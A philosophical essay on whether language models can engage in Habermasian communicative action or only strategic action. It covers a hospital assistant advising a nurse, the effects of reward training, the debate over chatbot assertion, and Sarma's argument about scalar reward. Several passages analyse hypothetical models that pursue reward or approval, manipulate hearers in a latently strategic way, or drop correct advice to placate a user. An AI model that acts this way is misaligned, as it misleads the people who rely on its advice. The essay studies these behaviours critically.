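# Whether AI Systems Can Engage in Communicative Action and Represent Normative Claims

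## Communicative action, strategic action and reward training

In the social theory of the German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), communicative action is action in which people coordinate by reaching agreement on claims that each is free to accept or reject for reasons. Habermas contrasted it with strategic action, in which someone pursues their own ends by influencing other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* illustrates the difference with a snowy road in a small town. Neighbours act communicatively if they talk the problem over, find that they all want the road clear, and agree to take turns clearing it. A wealthy recluse acts strategically by calling the mayor and hinting that a campaign donation might not arrive. Both the neighbours and the recluse want a clear road, so the goal alone does not determine which kind of action it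 is.

The distinction between communicative and strategic action has a new use now that language models, programs that produce text, advise, explain and argue with very large numbers of people. Developers train these models partly by scoring what they write and making high-scoring text more likely. Being trained this way does not by itself show that a model speaks strategically, though it may. The argument that it does confuses several meanings of "built to get a high score", and it counts any speech aimed at a result as strategic, which Habermas did not. A related question is whether a language model can treat "you ought to do this" as a claim that needs justification, or can only produce the words where people tend to produce them.

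### Four models of action

In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas (1984) distinguished four models of action from earlier social science. He sorted them by how each explains why people with different goals can act together.

In the teleological model, familiar from economics, an actor has an end and chooses the means that look most suitable. The model becomes strategic when success depends on other people's decisions and the actor has to take those into account. People then coordinate only to the extent that their separate calculations happen to fit together. In normatively regulated action, members of a group follow norms they already share, because tradition and upbringing have given them the same expectations. The idea of dramaturgical action comes from the American sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a series of performances in which people are an audience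 for one another and judge whether the performer is sincere. In communicative action, participants use language to reach a shared understanding of their situation and coordinate their plans on that basis.

Habermas was explicit that people who act communicatively still pursue their own goals, and that they use talk to coordinate what they do, which includes more than talking. A surgical team that agrees on a plan is still acting communicatively when it operates.

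The distinction between these models of action may not be clean. The philosopher Italo Alves, in *Performance and Critical Theory*, argues that Habermas was too suspicious of Goffman's performers and drew too sharp a line between the sincere and the staged. A speaker who thanks the audience at the end of a seminar talk fulfils an obligation, whatever the speaker feels. Much of what language models write is of this kind (apologies, thanks, offers of further help), and Alves gives a reason not to treat every such phrase as either heartfelt or a lie. The point carries less weight when a speaker tells somebody that they have a duty, because the hearer then wants more than adherence to convention.

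Later in the same book, Habermas reduced the scheme to a table that classifies actions by whether they involve other people as decision-makers and whether the actor is oriented toward success or toward reaching understanding.

| | Oriented toward success | Oriented toward reaching understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social | Instrumental action | (none) |
| Social | Strategic action | Communicative action |

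Instrumental action follows technical rules, and an observer can assess it by how efficiently it changes things in the world. Strategic action follows rules of rational choice and changes another person's decision. The cell for nonsocial action oriented to understanding is empty because nobody can reach an understanding alone. The table omits normatively regulated and dramaturgical action, but Habermas kept them as limiting cases of communicative action in which one aspect of speech is most prominent, the shared norm for normatively regulated action and the speaker's self-expression for dramaturgical action.

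Habermas tended to describe strategic actors as egoists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports that many critics reject this because people can act strategically without being selfish, and can cooperate stably while doing so. It adds that the assumption of selfishness is incidental to the distinction Habermas wanted to draw. A hypothetical AI program whose only goal was patients' welfare would still be a strategic speaker if it steered hospital staff with whatever words worked. Showing that a system has benevolent goals therefore does not show that it communicates in Habermas's sense.

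### Validity claims

Habermas thought that a person who acts communicatively, speaking to reach understanding, raises three validity claims together: truth, rightness and sincerity. She claims that what she says or takes for granted is true, that it is right for her to say or demand it under the norms that apply, and that she means it. She also implicitly guarantees that she could justify these claims if challenged. The hearer can answer yes or no, and either answer rests on reasons.

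His example is a professor who asks a seminar participant for a glass of water. The participant can refuse by disputing the request's rightness, saying that the professor shouldn't treat students as employees. He can dispute her sincerity by saying that she really wants to make him look bad in front of the others. Or he can dispute something the request assumes to be true by saying that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the session ends.

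People can settle claims to truth and rightness by argument, but no argument proves that a speaker means what she says. She can only make her sincerity credible by acting consistently with her words afterwards. It is harder still to judge whether a language model is sincere, because such models are good at producing sentences that sound sincere.

A rightness claim, the claim that an act, demand or norm is justified, also differs from a bare demand. Habermas compared "stop smoking" as a plain expression of will with the same words from a flight attendant who relies on safety regulations. Only threats and rewards back the plain demand, so they are the hearer's only reasons to comply. A passenger who resists the attendant can expect to hear about the regulations, and can then ask whether they are justified. So someone can contest a rightness claim on two levels, by asking whether the act fits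 the norm and whether the norm deserves to be followed.

Parts of this theory are not very secure. The philosopher Joseph Heath (1998) argues in *What is a Validity Claim?* that Habermas never precisely defined "validity claim", his central term, and said only that truth is one kind and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no good argument for there being exactly three validity claims, and cites Andreas Dorschel's objection that a hearer might also reject an utterance for its volume or style. Following later work by Heath, it also raises a problem for claims about what someone ought to do. Habermas held that understanding an utterance means knowing what would make it acceptable, but a person can apparently understand a claim about what is right without knowing how anyone would justify it. If so, a language model's grasp of the sentence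 "you ought to report this" would not by itself show that the model can handle the justification.

The three claims are still a good list of the ways people object to what they are told, and that list is most of what one needs to judge a conversation.

Hearers usually accept a speaker's claims without saying so. When a hearer rejects one and a quick clarification does not help, the parties can move to what Habermas called discourse, in which they argue about the disputed validity claim itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things that participants must presuppose for such argument to make sense: that it excludes nobody with something relevant to contribute, that all have an equal chance to contribute, that they mean what they say, and that only the strength of reasons moves them to agree or disagree. Real arguments never fully meet these conditions, but the conditions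 provide a standard for doubting a result. For norms, Habermas added the discourse principle: a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. The principle mainly serves to identify invalid norms, and an actual consensus does not by itself make a norm valid.

### Hidden strategy, and weak and strong forms

Strategic action can be open. When people haggle or one threatens another, both sides know what the other is doing. The more troublesome kind is latently strategic action, which works because the hearer takes it for an attempt to reach agreement. One of Habermas's examples is a host who tells a story late in the evening to delay a guest's departure, which depends on the guest listening to it as a story. Habermas concluded that such uses of language could not exist without the honest use. His readers still disagree about whether communicative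 action can ultimately be reduced to strategic action.

A speaker can hope for an effect without being a hidden strategist. Habermas once defined communicative action as speech in which the participants aim only to be understood and to have their claims accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this too strong and prefers a later definition in which they pursue that aim "without reservation", whatever else they want to bring about. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking wants the patient to stop, but she still acts communicatively if she lets the outcome depend on whether the patient accepts her reasons.

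Habermas also recognised speakers who deceive themselves, acting for success while sincerely believing that they are seeking agreement. Language models are harder to fit into his scheme. If training has favoured certain phrases because people responded well to them, and nothing in the model corresponds to an intention to hide this, the effect on the reader may be that of latently strategic action. Yet nobody is scheming, and perhaps there is nobody to be self-deceived. Habermas was writing about human speakers and did not have to classify such a case.

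Late in his career, Habermas divided communicative action into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, speakers raise only truth and sincerity claims. If a colleague announces that she will sign a contract in Tokyo tomorrow, her hearer needs to believe that she means it and can get there in time, but he does not have to share her reasons for signing. In the strong form, the parties also raise rightness claims and must accept them for the same reasons, which have to hold for both of them and not just for someone with the speaker's preferences. Their agreement extends to the goals themselves. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Habermas describes strong communicative action as one end of a spectrum, where people sincerely agree that their way of cooperating is good, right and free of factual error, and notes that complex societies often have to settle for less.

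Habermas said the strong form also presupposes that the speaker is autonomous, meaning able to bind their own will on the basis of insight into norms. An AI system could meet the weaker standard by reporting facts accurately and doing what it announces, and still lack this autonomy. The dispute about AI and "ought" is almost entirely about the strong form.

### A nurse and a dosing error

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to read medication charts. A prescription is for 5 milligrams of a sedative, the chart shows the patient received 10, and the patient seems fine. The assistant tells the nurse on duty, "You ought to report this dosing error."

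She might answer that there was no error, because the doctor raised the dose at noon and nobody has updated the chart. This challenges the truth of what the program assumes. She might accept that there was an error but still refuse to report it, because the ward's rules give that job to whoever gave the dose, and that was somebody else. This challenges rightness at the lower level. At the higher level, she could challenge the rule itself by saying that this hospital punishes people who report, so its reporting rule hides more errors than it reveals. Or she might dispute the program's sincerity by saying, "You don't mean that. The hospital's lawyers had you set up to tell everyone to report everything."

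A communicative speaker in the program's position would treat each of these as a possible reason to change the advice. It would look for the noon order and withdraw the claim if the order was there. It would explain the reason behind the rule about whose job it is (the next nurse on shift needs to know what the patient has had), and accept that somebody else should file the report if the nurse's reading of the rules was better. It would take the complaint about punishment seriously as an objection to the norm. Sincerity is always harder to show, but the speaker could disclose the hospital's instructions and, over the following weeks, give the same advice when a senior doctor made the error.

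A strategic speaker fixes its aim before the nurse speaks. If the aim is a filed report, it treats her objections as obstacles and judges its own replies only by whether they bring her closer to filing. An openly strategic speaker might threaten to notify her manager. A latently strategic one might tell her that patients come to harm when nurses stay silent, and choose that sentence because it works on conscientious people. The sentence may well be true, and it may be exactly what a communicative speaker would have said.

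The strategic speaker might instead want the nurse's approval, and so drop the matter as soon as she sounds annoyed and tell her that, on reflection, she is quite right. An onlooker can mistake this for openness to reasons, when the speaker is only responding to her annoyance. A communicative speaker would change course for a better reason, whereas a strategic speaker would do so for a better chance of success. Since either may stand firm or give way, that behavior alone doesn't distinguish them. An observer can look for the difference by varying the reasons while holding the pressure constant, then varying the pressure while holding the reasons constant.

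Habermas thought participants could usually tell communicative from strategic action, since competent speakers know whether they are trying to persuade someone with reasons or merely to get their way. This kind of evidence is mostly unavailable for a language model, because training shaped the model's reports about its own attitude as well as the rest of its behavior.

### How developers make a language model

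A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers give it stretches of text from a very large collection and have it assign a probability to each possible next fragment, which is a word or part of a word. Then they adjust the numbers slightly so that the fragment that actually followed becomes more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model predicts well, and people can generate text with it by drawing a fragment from its predictions, adding it to the text and repeating the process. At this stage, nothing rewards the model for its effect on a reader. It has learned how people argue, promise, scold and lie, and it will continue a text in any of these ways.

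A predictor of this kind makes an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further. They commonly start by training it to imitate examples of good answers. They then train it on scalar reward, a single number that scores an output or a course of action. The trained system is called a policy when it is viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Reward training changes those probabilities. The policy produces several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and the training procedure makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Developers often add a penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

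The number can come from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs by predicting which ones people prefer. It can then score millions of answers that no person reads. The number can also come from a checkable result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests, in which case a score of 1 or 0 is enough.

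Suppose that raters compare two replies to the nurse's remark about the noon order. One reply checks the order and stands by the advice, and the other apologises and withdraws it. A rater may prefer the apology because the nurse was right or simply because it is pleasant to read. The score is the same either way, because it records only the rater's verdict and not the reasons behind it, however carefully considered. Checkable results help only in part, since a program can look up whether the order existed, but no test like those used to grade code can determine whether the nurse ought to report.

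### Three things "optimises a payoff" can mean

People who call language models optimisers may have any of three claims in mind.

They may mean that the model was trained by reward. This is true of most current assistants, but it explains how the policy came to have its present probabilities, not what happens when the policy is in use. When the nurse reads the program's advice, the model ordinarily receives no score and its weights don't change. Parents who praise a child for telling the truth also shape behaviour by reward. The child may grow up to tell the truth for the sake of praise, as some adults do, but the praise alone doesn't show this.

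They may mean that the model's choices can be described as maximising something. If an agent's choices are consistent enough (for instance, it does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), a mathematician can assign numbers to the options so that the agent always picks the option with the highest number. The numbers summarise the choices and need not exist anywhere in the agent. A nurse who reports every error, whatever the consequences for herself, can be described as maximising a quantity that is highest when she reports. A schemer's choices can be described in the same way, so the description cannot show that either of them acts strategically.

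Or they may mean that the model pursues reward as its own aim. It would then in some way represent the score, or the approval of whoever gives the score, and choose its words to obtain it. Such a model would change its advice to the nurse if it learned that its graders' preferences had changed, even if the facts of the case and the hospital's norms stayed the same. This is strategic action, and if the nurse takes the advice as honest, it is latently strategic.

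The quick argument against language models works only with the last meaning. Reward training does not guarantee that a model will aim at the score, but it makes this possible, because a policy with that aim will tend to score well. Whether a given model has the aim is an empirical question. Finding that it does not would still not rule out strategic action, since the model might have picked up some other fixed aim, such as keeping the nurse content or getting the form filed, and might use its words for that. It is also possible that the training history matters in its own right, and that a system shaped by a single number cannot be bound by a norm whatever it now pursues. This claim needs a separate argument, which some philosophers have offered.

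### Four positions

One view holds that language models cannot act communicatively because they do not share in the lifeworld, the background of knowledge, practices and relationships that speakers take for granted. Another holds that their training prevents it, because a system trained on scalar reward can only weigh a norm against other sources of reward, while someone bound by a norm does not treat it as one more thing to weigh. Against both views, some rational choice theorists hold that following norms can itself be part of choosing rationally, so a system may optimise and still be guided by what it ought to do. A fourth view requires only a reliable commitment to norms, meaning that the system keeps to them dependably and answers for its conduct, whatever produces the behaviour.

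## The view that language models lack the shared life that communication requires

Habermas never wrote at length about language models, so others have had to work out what his theory implies for them. The philosopher Paolo Monti made a detailed attempt in *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024) and revised it in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026). Both papers conclude that language models contribute to conversations but are not communicative agents, because they do not share the lifeworld of the people they talk to.

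### Performance without competence

The argument borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between linguistic competence, a speaker's implicit knowledge of the rules of a language, and performance, the use of language on a particular occasion. Habermas extended the idea to communicative competence, the know-how people need to address one another with claims that the hearer can accept or dispute. Monti grants that language models perform impressively but denies that they have full competence. They learn from written text, whereas children learn to speak among people who point at things and talk about them.

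A different origin does not by itself show a lack of competence, since a child learns to add and a calculator is built to, yet both can add. Monti's main argument is that a language model has none of the relations that validity claims rest on. In Habermas's theory, a truth claim relies on the speaker's relation to the objective world, a rightness claim on relations with other members of a social world, and a sincerity claim on the speaker's relation to their own inner world.

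The hospital assistant in the earlier example states that the patient received 10 milligrams, but it has never been in a room with a patient. It tells the nurse that she ought to report the error, though it is not her colleague and has never had to report an error of its own. If it adds that it is concerned, Monti would say that its designers gave it a concerned manner and that it has no actual concern. When the nurse objects, the program can produce a fitting reply, but it cannot go back to the relation that would settle the matter. Monti calls its competence derivative because whatever standing its claims have comes from the people who wrote its training text.

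Monti argues that language models lack agency as well as competence. Communicative agents recognise each other as people who can act on reasons and answer for what they do, and they acquire this status by growing up in a linguistic community. They are also reflexive, meaning that they can step back from the rules they follow and revise them. A language model adapts to its user, for instance by correcting a mistake the user points out, but its developers set its guidelines and often do not disclose them. Monti says that if the developers ban a word, the chatbot can neither use it nor contest the ban.

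Monti allows that better explanations would narrow the gap. If a chatbot could show which training sources mattered most to a statement, instead of generating another plausible string of words, it would at least treat the user as someone who is owed an explanation. But on Monti's account the exchange would still be one-sided, because the nurse might end it convinced of something and the chatbot could not share that conviction.

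The 2026 version calls such systems "linguistic machines", meaning speakers with extensive communicative performance but no communicative agency. Monti thinks they can do harm because people use their words. If the hospital instructs its assistant to call dosing errors "variances", nurses who consult it every day may start to describe and judge their work in those terms, without anyone having argued for the change. Monti regards this as a possible form of domination, since the people affected have no say in it. This worry still applies if the rest of the argument fails, because it requires only a machine that influences how people talk and an institution that controls the machine.

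### Computers, altered humans and animals

Habermas thought that comparing minds with computers was misleading because it suggests an isolated mind running its own program, and so leaves out socialisation. In his view, people develop minds by coming to share meanings that exist outside any one head, in language and in cultural products such as books. He called these shared meanings the "objective mind" and allowed that they can, in a sense, program individual brains.

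Monti notes that the remark fits language models rather well. Training forms them from the same store of shared meanings that forms people, so they partly escape Habermas's objection to the computer analogy. But Monti thinks they lack a "subjective mind", an individual who comes out of the process with an identity and a life to plan. Monti bases this on how the systems operate and what kind of text they produce, which is too little evidence for a firm conclusion about anyone's inner life.

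Habermas worried about genetically altered humans for another reason. He argued that if parents or scientists designed a person's capacities, that person and the designers could never exchange roles, so they could not relate as equals. Monti draws a parallel with artificially made speakers. The parallel supports the claim that such speakers would not be their makers' equals, but it doesn't help to show that they would be unable to communicate, because nothing in Habermas's case suggests that an altered person could not argue or make a promise.

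Habermas's account of animals comes closer to what Monti needs. He held that when animals take part in human interactions, people acquire something like moral duties towards them and must look after their claims as trustees, since animals cannot bear responsibility themselves. So something can take part in social life without being a peer. Monti applies this to language models and assigns all the responsibility to humans. But people owe care to animals because animals can be harmed, whereas the duties Monti describes protect those who read what the machine writes. Under these duties, anyone who brings AI-written text into a public debate should disclose its origin and be ready to defend its claims. Owners, developers, users and those who pass the text on share responsibility, in proportions that vary by case.

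### The claim that these conversations are only instrumental

Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026), in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds*, take a harsher view, arguing that interactions with systems such as ChatGPT can only be instrumental. In their view, the system produces probable sentences without understanding the conversation. Its statements are biased and inconsistent over time, which makes it unreliable and "therefore not sincere". No one can trace the biases to their source by asking the system, because it is not aware of what its judgements are based on.

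Because a language model still seems to converse, Martineau and colleagues describe it as a colonialist agent. They argue that it spreads into work and private life, where people used to build a common world by talking to each other, and gives them the illusion that they are still doing so. One of their examples is a romantic relationship with a chatbot, which is easier than one with a person because the user can tailor it. They want to limit the technology to clearly defined instrumental uses.

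This argument is weaker than Monti's. Unreliability does not imply insincerity, since a forgetful friend may still be sincere. The description of a machine that emits probable sentences also fits a model best before reward training. A model that has had reward training may be worse from Habermas's point of view, but for a different reason.

The word "only" is also a problem. A nurse who asks the assistant for a maximum dose is using a tool. If she argues with it about whether the reporting rule is fair, she is trying to reach an understanding about a norm, even if there is nobody there to reach it with. Two nurses who disagree about its answer are acting communicatively with each other. The worry that people will talk less among themselves could be right even if none of these exchanges is purely instrumental, but it is a prediction about behaviour that studies would have to confirm.

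### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Philosophers of language are having a parallel dispute, mostly without drawing on Habermas, about whether chatbots can assert things, meaning put them forward as true. If a chatbot cannot assert even that the chart lists 10 milligrams, it can hardly claim that the nurse has a duty. The linguist Reinhard Karger, who does draw on Habermas, argues in *Chatbots are not conversation partners* (2025) that people who assert something seek agreement and are liable for what they say, while a chatbot makes no claims and only generates output that users may mistake for them.

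*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) presents a respectable case for the opposing view, that chatbots can make assertions, before turning to the objections. Chatbots have the function of informing people, and people keep using them partly because they do inform them. They also seem to switch between kinds of speech. A false sentence is acceptable in a story the user requested but counts as an error in answer to a factual question. Chatbots also defend, explain and withdraw statements under criticism, which is much of what listeners expect from someone who asserts something.

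Critics respond that chatbots do not understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, cannot reason about a listener's mind, and are not subject to the norms that make an utterance an assertion. Williams and Bayne think that several of these abilities come in degrees. On belief, they cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether a statement given to the model was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence of something like belief, since the internal state both tracks truth and affects what the model does. It is weaker evidence that a model stands behind its own statements, because one can represent a sentence as true without vouching for it.

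The objection from norms is harder to assess. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may fix that, but they argue that other agents still cannot sanction the resulting model.

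As Williams and Bayne report, Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker is open to sanction when listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may give it a kind of sensitivity. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for it. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Nobody would say that the button punishes the thermometer. To be punished, it would probably have to be conscious or care about something.

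Williams and Bayne respond with the example of a toddler who says "zoo!" when someone asks about her day. She only partly understands the word and what her listener knows, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense either. They call what she does proto-assertion, a stage on the way to full assertion, and place chatbots in the same broad category, though with different strengths and gaps. They exclude the thermometer because it cannot explain or defend its readings.

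The toddler is a real problem for Butlin and Viebahn, but she supports the case for chatbots less than it seems. Adults answer for her now and expect her to answer for herself as she grows up. Nobody currently has a comparable expectation of a hospital's AI assistant. Her case also concerns reports of fact, while the nurse's case depends on obligation. Listeners may believe what a toddler says about the zoo without thinking that she can put them under an obligation.

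Perhaps a person asserts things through the machine. Williams and Bayne take this idea from Philip Nickel, who gives the example of a father who sends his 8-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes. They object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position, since no human chose or endorsed the particular sentence. The idea works better for a police department that endorses in advance whatever fines its system issues, and a hospital could adopt its assistant's advice in the same way. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also argues that naming an owner for the speech does not close the responsibility gap, because users cannot make sense of the exchange unless they attribute the speech to the chatbot. People must then either broaden their notion of responsibility or deny that the machine really speaks.

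Answering for a claim requires someone to supply grounds that others can contest and someone to accept responsibility for making it. Part of the confusion comes from treating these as one thing. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) distinguishes them and points out that either can happen without the other. For example, a hospital can accept liability for advice that nobody can justify, and an assistant can give excellent grounds for advice that nobody takes responsibility for. Language models are already useful for supplying grounds, and the dispute over whether they can make assertions is mostly about responsibility.

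### Premises that depend on the technology

Monti's claim that language models have no access to the world was reasonably accurate for the chatbots of 2023, since many answered from their training alone. Systems in 2026 search the web, query databases, run programs and process images and sound. Some work for hours on tasks where each result affects the next step. A hospital assistant of this kind can check the live medical record, which is not part of its training text, find the noon order and withdraw its advice.

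The assistant's reliance on what other people recorded does not set it apart from a night nurse, who also reads records to learn what happened at noon. Monti anticipated in 2024 that models might soon deal more directly with the real world, but doubted that this would amount to a living relation with a lifeworld. Monti thereby changes the argument, conceding access to facts but requiring something else, presumably that the facts matter to the speaker.

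Monti also wrote that language models have no actions beyond their writing, so nobody can test their sincerity by comparing their words with their deeds. This premise is out of date too. If an assistant with access to the hospital's systems promises to notify the pharmacy, the nurse can check whether it did, which is as good a test of sincerity as any Habermas had for human speakers.

The example of the banned word conflates breaking a rule, criticising it and changing it. A filter that deletes a word does prevent the model from getting it to the user, but training only makes forbidden outputs less likely, and users regularly induce models to produce them. Models can also criticise their instructions and point out where two of them conflict, though they usually cannot change them, because that decision belongs to the developers. The nurse can't change the hospital's reporting rule by herself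 either, but she can complain, organise with colleagues or resign, and the hospital has reasons to take notice. Developers could give models a comparable way to have their objections considered. Those objections might still be a product of training and not respond to reasons at all, which experiments would need to test.

Monti cites 2023 work by Trott and colleagues on whether language models can understand other minds, and Williams and Bayne, reviewing research up to 2024, judged the models' abilities "at best brittle". Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the findings cannot show what language models are unable to do now. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues from principle instead. Tiehen holds that understanding other minds means having a theory of what causes behaviour and, drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl,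 that language models cannot learn causal relations. Tiehen concludes that they cannot understand other minds and therefore cannot perform speech acts, which require that understanding.

The causal premise looks doubtful for systems that act. A program that changes one line of code and reruns a failing test is intervening and observing the effect, which is how people often find causes. Williams and Bayne add that ordinary adult conversation may rely on cruder ways of tracking a listener than the classical theories of assertion demand. If so, a model without a full theory of mind could still track enough about the nurse to tell her about an order she hasn't seen.

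### What more capability would not supply

Socialisation is the obvious candidate for something that no gain in capability could provide, since no model has grown up among people. But that history might matter in itself, or only because it produces an ability. Monti quotes Habermas as writing that people become responsible authors of their actions "only with the ability to participate in the practice of exchanging reasons". This suggests that growing up matters largely because it is how humans get that ability. If a model could acquire the ability another way, its lack of a childhood would be no objection. Someone who thinks a childhood is necessary anyway needs a separate argument, and Monti does not really give one.

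Mutual recognition is a better candidate because it is a relation, not a skill. Habermas held that people who seek understanding within a shared lifeworld can and must recognise each other as responsible. A model cannot bring this about alone, however well it argues. But people extend recognition to those they think can act on reasons, so evidence about a model's capabilities bears on whether withholding recognition from it is justified. Schlangen (2025) shows that if assertion requires personhood, one can conclude either that language models do not assert because they are not persons, or that they are persons because they assert. Which conclusion seems sensible depends on whether one was surer beforehand that models are not persons or that they assert.

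Responsibility is the part of the argument that holds up best. More capable models will give better grounds for their claims, but that does not make them bear the consequences of a bad claim. If the assistant's advice gets the nurse into trouble, she can complain to the hospital, but the assistant may be serving a thousand other wards at that moment, and the developer may replace it next month. Records, stable identities and legal liability could solve part of this problem, since companies already answer for their statements without having had a childhood or an inner life. But companies consist of people, and those people lose money or face a court. The view that asks only for reliable commitment has to show that dependable conduct could substitute for being exposed to consequences in this way.

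If all of Monti's conceptual points hold, a language model would lack the standing to make demands on the nurse as an equal, and its "you ought to" would not bind her as a colleague's might. But the reason it gives her could still be a good one. She can examine the claim that the next nurse needs to know what the patient received without settling who, if anyone, is making it. She can also defend that claim to her colleagues as her own.

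Even if the lifeworld argument succeeds, it does not follow that the model acts strategically. Habermas's categories classify the actions of agents, and a system that is not a communicative agent may not be a strategic agent either. To show that the model's speech is strategic, a critic needs a premise about what the model pursues, and the lifeworld argument does not contain one.

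## The view that a system trained on scalar reward cannot be bound by norms

Sarma (2026) claims in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that training on scalar reward makes a language model a maximiser of a single number, and that no maximiser can be bound by a norm. On this view, even if a hospital gave its assistant a stable identity, legal liability and colleagues who recognised it, the assistant's "you ought to report this" would be only a high-scoring output. The assistant could never take part in the strong form of communicative action, in which speakers bind themselves by norms they accept.

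### Sarma's argument

Sarma begins by distinguishing rules from norms. A rule lists what is forbidden, and a programmer can hard-code it. A norm such as "do not assert what your evidence doesn't support" covers situations nobody listed, and applying it takes judgement about how much evidence is enough. Sarma's main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it answered that they were. Sarma thinks that ChatGPT worked as designed, producing the text most likely to satisfy a preference for helpful, confident answers, and that the lawyers erred by treating it as a witness.

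Sarma requires two capacities of anything governed by norms. "Incommensurability" is the capacity to treat some boundaries as prohibitions rather than as weights to trade off. "Apophatic responsiveness" is the capacity to stop when something threatens such a boundary, even if continuing has the highest expected value. The stop has to come from an alarm that detects the threat without reasoning about it, because a system that used reasoning to conclude that its reasoning was compromised would be relying on the reasoning in doubt. Sarma compares the alarm to the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove, and to a watchdog timer, a device that resets a computer when its software hangs.

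The argument then runs as follows.

1. A system governed by norms has some boundaries that it never trades for anything else.
2. It can also stop when something threatens such a boundary, and it stops because it detects the threat, not because stopping scores higher.
3. In a system trained by reward, the maximising of one objective determines every internal step and every output.
4. A single objective puts all values on one scale, so enough of one value always outweighs another.
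5. A maximiser always produces the highest-scoring output, so it never stops and only moves on to the next best option.
6. By 3 and 4, a system trained by reward has no boundaries that it never trades. By 3 and 5, it cannot stop for the sake of one. So norms do not govern it.

Nothing in these steps depends on how large or skilled the model is, and Sarma concludes that no variant of reward training escapes.

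The premises about norms are weaker than they look, though premise 1 is fairly modest because it requires only that some boundaries be absolute. A nurse who delays a report to treat a cardiac arrest is yielding to another duty, not to an incentive. The alarm in premise 2 is harder to accept. Norms as Sarma describes them take judgement to apply, yet the alarm has to work without inference, and noticing that a citation lacks support is not much like touching a hot stove. The worry about compromised reasoning applies to every kind of monitor, since timers and reflexes also fail and no monitor can establish its own reliability. An alarm that no argument could change would also fit poorly with Habermas's discourse, in which a participant has to be able to change its mind about a rule. The nurse, for example, may have a good case that the hospital's reporting rule is unjustified.

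### Accuracy worth 100, satisfaction worth 10

Sarma illustrates premise 4 with an example in which accuracy contributes 100 to the reward and user satisfaction contributes 10. A maximiser will then sacrifice accuracy whenever that yields 101 units of satisfaction. This is true only if satisfaction can get that high. If the most pleasing reply possible earns 10, the maximiser never sacrifices accuracy, because it would be certain to lose 100 and could gain at most 10.

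When the system is uncertain, it again trades accuracy for satisfaction. Suppose the assistant can tell the nurse, without checking, that there was no noon order, and there is a 5% chance that this is wrong. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, and a quick answer gains 10 in satisfaction, so a system that maximises expected reward gives the quick answer. With these numbers it accepts any risk of inaccuracy below 10%. Raising the weight of accuracy to 10,000 lowers the limit to 0.1%, but no finite weight lowers it to zero. An infinite weight would, but it would also give every reply with any chance of error an expected value of minus infinity, so a reply with a 1% chance of being wrong would score no better than one with a 99% chance. Sarma rejects infinite penalties as mathematically unstable, and this inability to rank replies is a good reason to reject them.

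A maximiser of expected reward can treat a constraint as absolute when a breach would be certain, provided the possible gains are bounded, but it can't give the same priority to avoiding every risk of a breach. Whether it can still be bound by a norm depends on what the norm forbids. Conscientious people routinely take small risks of being wrong, and they would hardly ever speak if they gave absolute priority to avoiding error. A nurse who tells a patient's daughter the visiting hours from memory risks being wrong but isn't lying.

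Sarma's example of a norm forbids asserting without enough evidence, and someone can follow it and still be wrong. The assistant can know when it answers whether it looked for the noon order. If developers subtract 100 points for any answer given without looking, true or false, the 5% no longer affects the calculation, and the 10 points for pleasing the nurse never outweigh the penalty. In Joseph Heath's model of norms, acts likewise have value separate from their outcomes. A system may still be unsure whether its evidence is sufficient, as a nurse may be.

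### Absolute priority on a single scale

A lexicographic ordering that puts accuracy first always prefers the more accurate reply and considers satisfaction only when replies are equally accurate. Sarma claims that the argument applies to these orderings too, because a system has to stop improving accuracy at some point and start on satisfaction, and that point shows the rate at which it trades one for the other. But a strict lexicographic ordering has no such point. A version with a "good enough" level of accuracy does have one, yet below that level it gives up no accuracy for any amount of satisfaction, so the level is a boundary.

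Single numbers can also represent a lexicographic ordering whenever there are finitely many options. Numbering the options 1, 2, 3 and so on from worst to best always gives the lexicographically better option the higher number. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on reply length has finitely many possible replies, so one score could rank them all with accuracy strictly first.

This does not work in general. Suppose accuracy and satisfaction both vary continuously. Each level of accuracy then needs its own stretch of the number line, from the score of its least satisfying reply to that of its most satisfying one, and no two stretches may overlap. Every stretch contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of accuracy. There are too few, because the fractions can all be put in a numbered list, unlike the points of a continuous scale.

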